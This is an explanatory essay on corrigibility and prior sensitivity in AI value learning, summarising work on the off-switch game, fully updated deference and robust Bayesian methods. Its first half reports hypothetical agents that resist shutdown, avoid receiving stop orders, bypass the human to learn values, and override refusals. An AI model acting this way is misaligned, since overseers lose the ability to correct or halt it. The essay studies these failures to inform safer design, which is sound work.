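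Even if a person never errs, an assistant may misunderstand them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. If its prior for the hotel's value is uniform from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the prior is uniform from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. A 2 percent chance of mistaking a yes for a no, or the reverse, would lower the value of asking to 17.5 in the first case and 39.7 in the second. The assistant with the second, more confident prior would then book without asking, because booking at once is still worth 40.

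Neth also argues that some agents would turn down free information. The result that information never hurts assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or suspects that its own updating is unreliable. That suspicion is reasonable because exact updating is usually too hard to compute.

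An agent may also skip asking because it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

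| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to approve on version 2 and refuse on version 1, for an average of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code. Neither has a wrong prior, so an assistant that doesn't ask isn't necessarily overconfident. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often.

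### An agent with an error in it

An off switch is most useful when a designer has made a mistake, but the guarantee in the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a game to show what can happen when they aren't. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the paperclips and staples example.)

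An agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 half the time and −50 otherwise. A person who knows what the risky option is worth recommends one of the two. The agent assumes that people recommend the better option at least 99 percent of the time, so if it has no errors, it follows the recommendation.

In 10 percent of cases, however, the agent's reward function has a sign error, and the agent believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the agent takes the risky option whatever the person recommends. The agent is faulty and the option is harmful in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if everything goes as well as possible in all other cases, the average is −1.05, so the person would be better off without the agent.

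Carey then lets the person order the agent to stop after it has started on the risky option, and stopping gives a result of 0. The order doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey, because a faulty agent still expects to get 2 or 54 by continuing.

The result is different if the designer builds the agent so that it must obey an order to stop. The person can then recommend the safe option every time and order a stop whenever the agent sets out on the risky one. The outcome is worth 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the agent works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. A built-in stop protects the person because it works regardless of what the agent believes. But the order has to reach the agent, and Carey shows that a faulty agent will avoid situations where it can receive the order if it finds a way to do so.

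Carey's worked example has an error in the reward function, but he says a trivial change would produce the same problem with a wrong prior. For example, suppose the reward function is correct, but the faulty agent starts out almost certain that the risky option is worth 2. If it assumes that people choose their recommendation at random 1 percent of the time, a recommendation of the safe option multiplies the odds it assigns to harm by 199. It will still take the risky option if its prior probability of harm was below about 1 in 10,000. If that prior was below about 1 in a million, it will also continue after an equally informative order to stop.

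Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough to verify, and should work even if the rest of the system is full of errors. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids making the agent's willingness to accept correction depend on its uncertainty about what people want. It does this by giving the agent separate utility functions, ranked by priority.

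### Would a broader prior help?

Stuart Russell, who helped design the off-switch game, thinks a suitable prior can prevent these failures. In a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covered in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell argued that an agent becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designer gave every better goal a prior probability of zero. He said an agent that starts with a weak prior will observe, ask permission and act cautiously while it is still unsure. He added that a prior can leave out the true utility function without much harm if it includes one close enough to give people 99.9 percent of the achievable value. The agent will then probably still do far better for them than they could do on their own.

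Broadening the prior helps in the off-switch game, but giving the truth some positive probability isn't enough. Suppose the overconfident robot mixes its prior with the first robot's wider one. If each question lowers its utility by 0.01, it asks only if the wider prior has a weight of at least 12 percent. With a weight of 1 percent, it would still act without asking.

An overly broad prior also makes an agent less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot received a noisy signal of what the person wanted. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian posterior. More uncertainty made it more inclined to ask but worse at choosing what to propose, and this reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot must be uncertain if it is to defer to a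 person who makes mistakes. Its model assumes that the person and the robot both know the prior, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely in practice.

### Checking the model against orders

An agent could also use people's orders to check whether its model of them is wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, uses it to update its estimate of the person's reward function, and then decides whether to obey. If its model is correct and the person sometimes errs, a Bayesian robot does better on average than one that always obeys. The Bayesian robot disobeys more as it learns, until it follows only the orders that really are best.

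Milli and colleagues show that a Bayesian robot may disobey even the first order it receives, because its prior can outweigh the order. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior, obeys the first order as long as some reward function would make the ordered action the best one. The Bayesian robot is also sensitive to a wrong value of α, but the maximum-likelihood robot isn't, since a wrong α only rescales its estimate.

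In simulations with ten possible actions, the researchers then gave the maximum-likelihood robot the wrong list of features (the aspects of an action that affect its reward). When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right list, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. When the list left out relevant features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed.

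Their remedy uses the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should almost always obey a first order. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its features are probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and about as well when they weren't.

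Carey objects that the check relies on other parts of the model being correct. He imagines an agent that can't tell a good action from a bad one. The person orders the good action every time, so the agent appears to predict the orders perfectly and passes the check. From then on, it performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will never shut down.

The check also can't detect a wrong prior over the reward functions the agent considers, because it tests the maximum-likelihood estimate, which doesn't depend on the prior. It is best suited to detecting when the designer has left a reward function out of that set.

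### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's main objection to relying on uncertainty is that the agent may eventually learn all it can. Once it expects no more useful evidence from people, it has no reason to defer to them, even if it is still uncertain. It will then act on its average estimate of what they want. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. He adds that an agent can foresee this point and may resist being shut down now to reach it.

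The off-switch game leaves out this possibility because the robot can learn about U only by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If the first robot faces a person who gives the wrong answer 3 percent of the time, deferring is worth about 1.048. If the robot can find out U some other way at a loss of 0.01, bypassing the person is worth about 1.073. The robot starts out very uncertain, which gives it a reason to learn about U but not necessarily to defer.

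Freedman and Gleave show that an agent may stay switched on even when the person is its only source of information. In their example, an agent has 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. It proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. The agent would have no reason to refuse if there were only one round, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the second action. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" removes the problem, because an order to shut down then implies that no other action is worth trying.

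They also note that the disobedient agents in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out an action the person has just rejected. This is reassuring about agents that are still uncertain, but the overconfident robot and Carey's faulty agent both go ahead with the rejected action.

If the agent's final estimate is accurate, little goes wrong when it stops deferring. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Russell and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell thinks this could happen only if the agent's prior ruled out the truth. Yudkowsky thinks that any learning rule we currently know how to write would lead to an average estimate far from real human values, no matter how much the agent observed.

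Yudkowsky doesn't prove so strong a claim, but Russell's condition is too narrow, because a prior can include the truth and still leave the agent permanently wrong. Several reward functions may fit everything the person does. In the off-switch game, the robot knows how the person chooses, so it can conclude from an order whether the action is good. If it also has to infer how the person chooses, the same order can support opposite conclusions.

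Suppose agent B, which gave 9 to 1 odds that the person cares about health rather than sweet taste, offers the bitter medicine and the person refuses. If B assumes that everyone who cares about sweet taste would refuse, and that half of those who value health would also refuse out of reflex, its odds fall to 4.5 to 1. That is still above the 3 to 1 at which it gives the medicine, so it overrides the refusal. If B instead assumes that everyone refuses bitter medicine, no number of refusals would change its odds.

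## What can a designer do when the prior decides the answer?

When an agent overrides a refusal because of odds that someone chose without much thought, its designer needs to know how much the decision depends on those odds. Statisticians have ways to measure this dependence and to report a range of answers instead of one. A designer can also make the agent more cautious, or give it evidence that one person's behaviour in one environment can't provide. Most of these responses still require the designer to defend an assumption, though a different one.

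### Changing the prior a little

The obvious check is to run the agent again with another prior, but this can be slow, and the designer has to think of a suitable alternative. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a quicker check, which raises the prior to a power α close to 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. For a normal prior, doubling α halves the variance. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the Boltzmann formula.) Applied to reward functions, the calculation has four steps:

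1. Draw a large sample of reward functions from the agent's ordinary posterior.
2. Give each one a weight of p(R)^(α − 1), where p(R) is its prior density. The weighted sample approximates the posterior under the changed prior, so nobody has to repeat the inference.
3. Measure how far the quantities of interest have moved.
4. Do the same with the likelihood in place of the prior, which is like having slightly more or less data.

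If changing the prior and changing the likelihood each shift the posterior, the prior and the data probably conflict. If only changing the prior has much effect, the data contain little evidence on the question.

Kallioinen and colleagues checked a model that predicts body fat from 13 measurements, with the same normal prior for every coefficient. Nothing about the estimates had looked wrong, but their index of sensitivity to the prior was 0.12 for wrist circumference, above their warning level of 0.05. It was at most 0.03 for the other measurements. Wrists vary much less between people than waists do, so a prior that barely affected the waist coefficient had pulled the wrist coefficient towards zero. With priors scaled to each measurement, the wrist estimate changed from −1.45 to −1.86.

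The same check works on agent B, whose odds of health against sweet taste were 9 to 1 after many apples. Raising the prior to the power α turns these odds into 9^α to 1. At α = 1/2 they are 3 to 1, the odds at which the agent is indifferent about giving the bitter medicine. Changing the power of the likelihood doesn't affect the odds, which correctly shows that lunches contain no evidence about the two motives.

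Agent A passes the check because its prior odds of 1 to 1 stay the same at any power, yet its decision to withhold the medicine depends just as heavily on its prior. Kallioinen and colleagues note that power-scaling has no effect on flat priors, which is a serious limitation here because uniform priors are very common in inverse reinforcement learning. Power-scaling also can't move the centre of a prior without changing its shape. The check can reveal that a conclusion depends on the prior, but it doesn't reduce that dependence. Kallioinen and colleagues caution designers against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the warnings stop.

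### Reporting a range

A more demanding approach is to update a set of priors and report the lowest and highest answers. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews several ways to choose the set. In one that James Berger and others studied in the 1980s, the designer keeps a share 1 − ε of the original prior and lets the remaining ε be distributed in any way.

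The table applies this to agent B's original prior of 0.09 for health, 0.01 for sweet taste and 0.90 for a preference for crisps. It assumes the agent has since seen enough apples to rule out crisps.

| Share of the prior in doubt (ε) | Probability that the person values health | Expected value of giving the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.27 to 0.64 |
| 2% | 0.75 to 0.92 | −0.01 to 0.67 |
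| 10% | 0.43 to 0.95 | −1.29 to 0.81 |

Doubting 2 percent of the prior is enough to put the decision in question. B's prior for sweet taste was so small that moving a little probability there changes the odds a great deal. A single posterior of 0.90 does not show this sensitivity.

The designer still has to choose ε. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, avoid that choice. They keep one prior for φ, the part of the unknown that data can determine, because that prior's influence fades as data accumulate. For ψ, the part that data leave open, they allow every possible prior given φ.

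The results are easy to compute. The lowest probability of a claim under any of these priors is the posterior probability that φ makes the claim true regardless of ψ. If the unknown is a single number, each value of φ restricts it to a range, and the lowest and highest estimates are the posterior averages of the bottom and top of that range.

For the rounded records of what a person would pay for free time, this method gives the whole range from £20 to £30 instead of a single estimate of £25 or £22.56. With less data, the recorded average might also be uncertain, with a standard deviation of £1. The range that has at least 95 percent probability under every prior would then be £18.04 to £31.96.

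Giacomini and Kitagawa also measure how much of an answer's apparent precision comes from the prior, by comparing the width of the ordinary Bayesian interval with that of this wider one. With unlimited rounded data, the agent that estimated £22.56 was 95 percent sure the answer lay in a range £7.30 wide, while values across a £10 range are consistent with the data. Its prior therefore reduced the width by 27 percent. The flat prior reduced it by 5 percent.

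The prior's contribution can be large in practice. When Giacomini and Kitagawa studied how economic output responds to monetary policy, every 90 percent range they reported included zero. When they assumed only the direction of certain effects, the standard Bayesian answer came largely from the part of the prior that data can't revise. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes similar findings in other applications.

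Reporting a range avoids arbitrarily ranking reward functions that fit the data equally well, but the range still depends on the assumptions that determine which functions fit. Potential shaping also makes many of the ranges infinite unless the designer limits the size of rewards. And a range doesn't determine which action an agent should take. After the path to the park flooded, for example, waiting for the friend's car was worth between 0 and 9, depending on the reward function, and setting out was worth between 0 and 90.

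### Planning for the worst

One way to act without a ranking is to choose the action whose worst result is best. Another is minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. These two rules can lead to different choices, and either can also differ from the usual rule of maximising the average.

In this example, an agent has to deal with piles of paper on a desk while the owner is away. It considers three reward functions. The headings show the posterior probability of each.

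| Action | Owner wants a clear desk (80%) | Owner wants the papers filed (15%) | Owner works from the piles (5%) | Average | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers out | 10 | −10 | −10 | **6** | −10 | 14 |
| Put them in a box | 6 | 4 | −4 | 5.2 | −4 | **4** |
| Leave them alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 10 |

An agent that maximises average value throws the papers out. An agent that plans for the worst case leaves them alone, and an agent that minimises its largest possible regret puts them in a box.

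The last two agents ignore the percentages, so they don't depend on how the prior ranks the three reward functions. But they depend heavily on which functions are in the table. If the designer leaves out the owner who works from the piles, both agents use the box. If the designer adds an owner who wants private papers destroyed before visitors arrive, for whom throwing them out is worth 5, boxing them −15 and leaving them −20, both agents throw the papers out. They do so even if the chance of such an owner is one in a billion, which would hardly change the average.

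The two rules also depend on features of a reward function that behaviour can't reveal. Adding 10 to all three values for the owner who works from the piles doesn't change what that owner prefers, but it gives the box the best worst-case value. Regret is a difference between two values, so it isn't changed by adding a constant or by potential shaping from a given starting state. It does change with scale. If all the values for the owner who wants a clear desk were four times larger, the largest regret from using the box would be 16, and an agent minimising its largest regret would throw the papers out.

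Planning for the worst is closely related to reporting a range. Giacomini and colleagues prove that if we allow every prior for the part that the data leave open, an action's highest expected loss equals the posterior average of its worst loss over the feasible set. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies the same idea to regret in choosing economic policies. Giacomini and colleagues caution that choosing for the worst case after seeing the data can produce an inadmissible rule, meaning some other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one.

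### Caution that still uses probabilities

As a compromise, a designer can have the agent consider the worst part of the posterior instead of the single worst case. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses conditional value at risk, the average result over, say, the worst 5 percent of cases. In the desk example, an agent that considers the worst 5 percent leaves the papers alone. One that considers the worst 20 percent uses the box, which averages 2 over those cases, compared with 0 for leaving the papers and −10 for throwing them out. A possible owner with a one-in-a-billion probability has almost no influence on either agent.

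Their method maximises a weighted mixture of this measure and the ordinary average. In one test, an agent had to decide when to replace parts in an ageing machine. Under its prior, not replacing them carried a small penalty on average but some chance of a very large one. An agent that maximised the average never replaced anything. One that considered only the worst 1 percent of cases always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so earlier. Agents that maximised a mixture of the two gave up a little expected reward for much better results in bad cases. An agent can also be too cautious, and Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

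Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to bound an agent's regret. They sample reward functions from the posterior, calculate the regret of the agent's policy under each one, and sort the results. With 1,000 independent samples, they can be about 95 percent confident that the 961st smallest regret is at least as large as the regret in 95 percent of the posterior. This bound is usually much tighter than the worst case, which can come from a reward function that the demonstrations make very unlikely.

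The 95 percent confidence accounts only for sampling error. Brown and Niekum assume a uniform prior and leave the effect of other priors to future work. If the prior gives too little weight to the owner who works from the piles, more samples only estimate the wrong limit more precisely. Such risk-averse rules therefore reduce the harm from some errors in the prior, but their results still depend on it. The designer must also decide how large a share of bad cases to consider.

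### Watching people in several environments

The responses so far use evidence the agent already has. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the observer choose the environments in which to watch a person. They assume the person always acts optimally, rewards depend only on the state, and the observer can see the whole policy. If the observer can also choose any transition rule, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough to determine the reward function up to its scale and an added constant.

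A simple case shows why so few tests can be enough. Suppose a person's worst state is worth 0 and their best state is worth 1, and an observer offers them a choice between a third state for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. Their choice shows whether the third state is worth more or less than 1/2. Each further choice, with different odds, halves the remaining range, so after ten choices the observer knows the value to within 0.001. The choices rule out reward functions that put the value outside that range, so the observer doesn't need a prior to do so.

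Nobody can rearrange a person's world at will. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the more realistic case where the list of environments is fixed and demonstrations take significant effort to collect. The agent first tries each environment in turn to roughly estimate the rewards. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward function where its estimate is most uncertain.

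They proved that, after the first phase, the agent's regret in any environment on the list is at most proportional to

d × k / N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. N is the total number of demonstrations, k is the number of independent features of the reward function that the environments can reveal between them, and d is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The length of the list affects the first phase but not this rate. In an environment that isn't on the list, there is a second term, for features that matter there but that none of the listed environments reveals. It depends on how large the rewards could be, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

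Villin and colleagues tested this on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method saw 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, and the researchers then measured its worst regret across 1,000 new ones. One kind of list contained environments that all differed from one another to a similar degree, and the other mixed near-duplicates with unusual environments.

| Method | Worst regret, evenly varied list | Worst regret, unevenly varied list |
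|---|---|---|
| Always pick the most informative environment | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Take the environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Infer rewards from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copy the person's policy from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Variety mattered most on the first list, where taking turns worked almost as well as choosing carefully. With only one environment, inferring a reward function worked less well than copying the person.

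The agent in the first row skipped the initial phase, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it did slightly better than the full method. In a test with 100 mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which the person couldn't reach any goal. A person who wanders at random in such a maze shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same.

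These methods remove dependence on the prior, at least for the features that the environments reveal, but they transfer some of that dependence to the model of how people choose. Villin and colleagues assume that the amount of randomness in a person's choices is known, and show that a wrong assumption adds an error that grows with how far the person is from optimal. If the agent also has to infer the model of how people choose, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified may remain. An agent that only works alongside someone may also not see enough different environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning still leaves the reward function ambiguous if there is only one environment.

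### Asking

An agent can also ask questions. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person showing a robot how to place a vase in the middle of a table. The person might want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or next to a particular cup. Their robot finds the situation in which its current policy could have the highest regret, ignoring the most extreme few percent of the posterior, and asks what to do there. It repeats this until the highest such regret is below a limit the designer sets.

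The new method focuses the robot's questions on decisions that matter. In one grid, a robot using an older method asked twice about routes past a blue square that it couldn't avoid. With the new method, its second question was about a yellow square that it could avoid. Across random grids, the robot's regret fell faster with the new method.

The prior still affects which questions the robot asks and when it stops. Brown and colleagues use a uniform prior, but a robot that started out nearly certain an action was harmless could reach its limit and stop without ever asking about it, much like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game.

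Asking people why they choose apples can provide evidence about their motives that no number of observed lunches could. Suppose 80 percent of people who choose apples for their health say so when asked, and 20 percent of those who choose them for the taste give the same answer. One such answer multiplies the odds of health by 4, so Agent A's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and it gives the medicine. But if people tend to mention health because it sounds better, both groups might give that answer 80 percent of the time, and the agent could learn nothing from it. Asking replaces an assumption about values with one about how people answer questions, which is at least easier to test.

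### Learning the prior from other people

Finally, an agent can learn its prior from other people. In a hierarchical model, each person's values are a draw from a population, and the agent learns about the population from many people before it meets someone new. It still needs a prior over the population, but it can correct that prior with data.

For example, an agent might have records of 100 people offered the bitter medicine, 80 of whom took it because they valued their health. With a uniform prior over the share of people who value their health, the agent assigns a probability of 0.79 that the next person does. This exceeds the 0.75 it needs, so it gives the medicine. An agent with a more pessimistic prior, equivalent to having seen one person accept and nine refuse, reaches only 0.74 and withholds it. With 1,000 records and the same share, the two agents reach 0.80 and 0.79, and both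 give the medicine.

This works because the records show people facing the relevant choice. If the records covered only lunches, the agents would disagree as much as before. A designer can check for this with power-scaling, but Kallioinen and colleagues advise scaling only the prior over populations. They also note that scaling the likelihood imitates having more observations of each person, not more people.

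The model assumes that the new person is a random member of the population. When that is true, the population data can reduce error substantially. In the free-time example, suppose people's values have a mean of £10 and a standard deviation of £2, and each observation has an error of £6. After nine observations of one person, the typical error is £2 without the population data and about £1.41 with them. But errors are largest for the people who differ most from the population. For someone who really values an hour at £30, the estimate would average £20 after nine observations and £26 after 36.

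A designer also has to decide which population to place a person in. Perhaps 80 percent of everyone in the records took the medicine, but only 60 percent of people this person's age did. The odds are 4 to 1 in the first group and 1.5 to 1 in the second, and the agent's threshold is 3 to 1, so the choice of group changes the decision. A narrower group will probably resemble the person more closely, but it has fewer records, so the prior over populations again has more influence.
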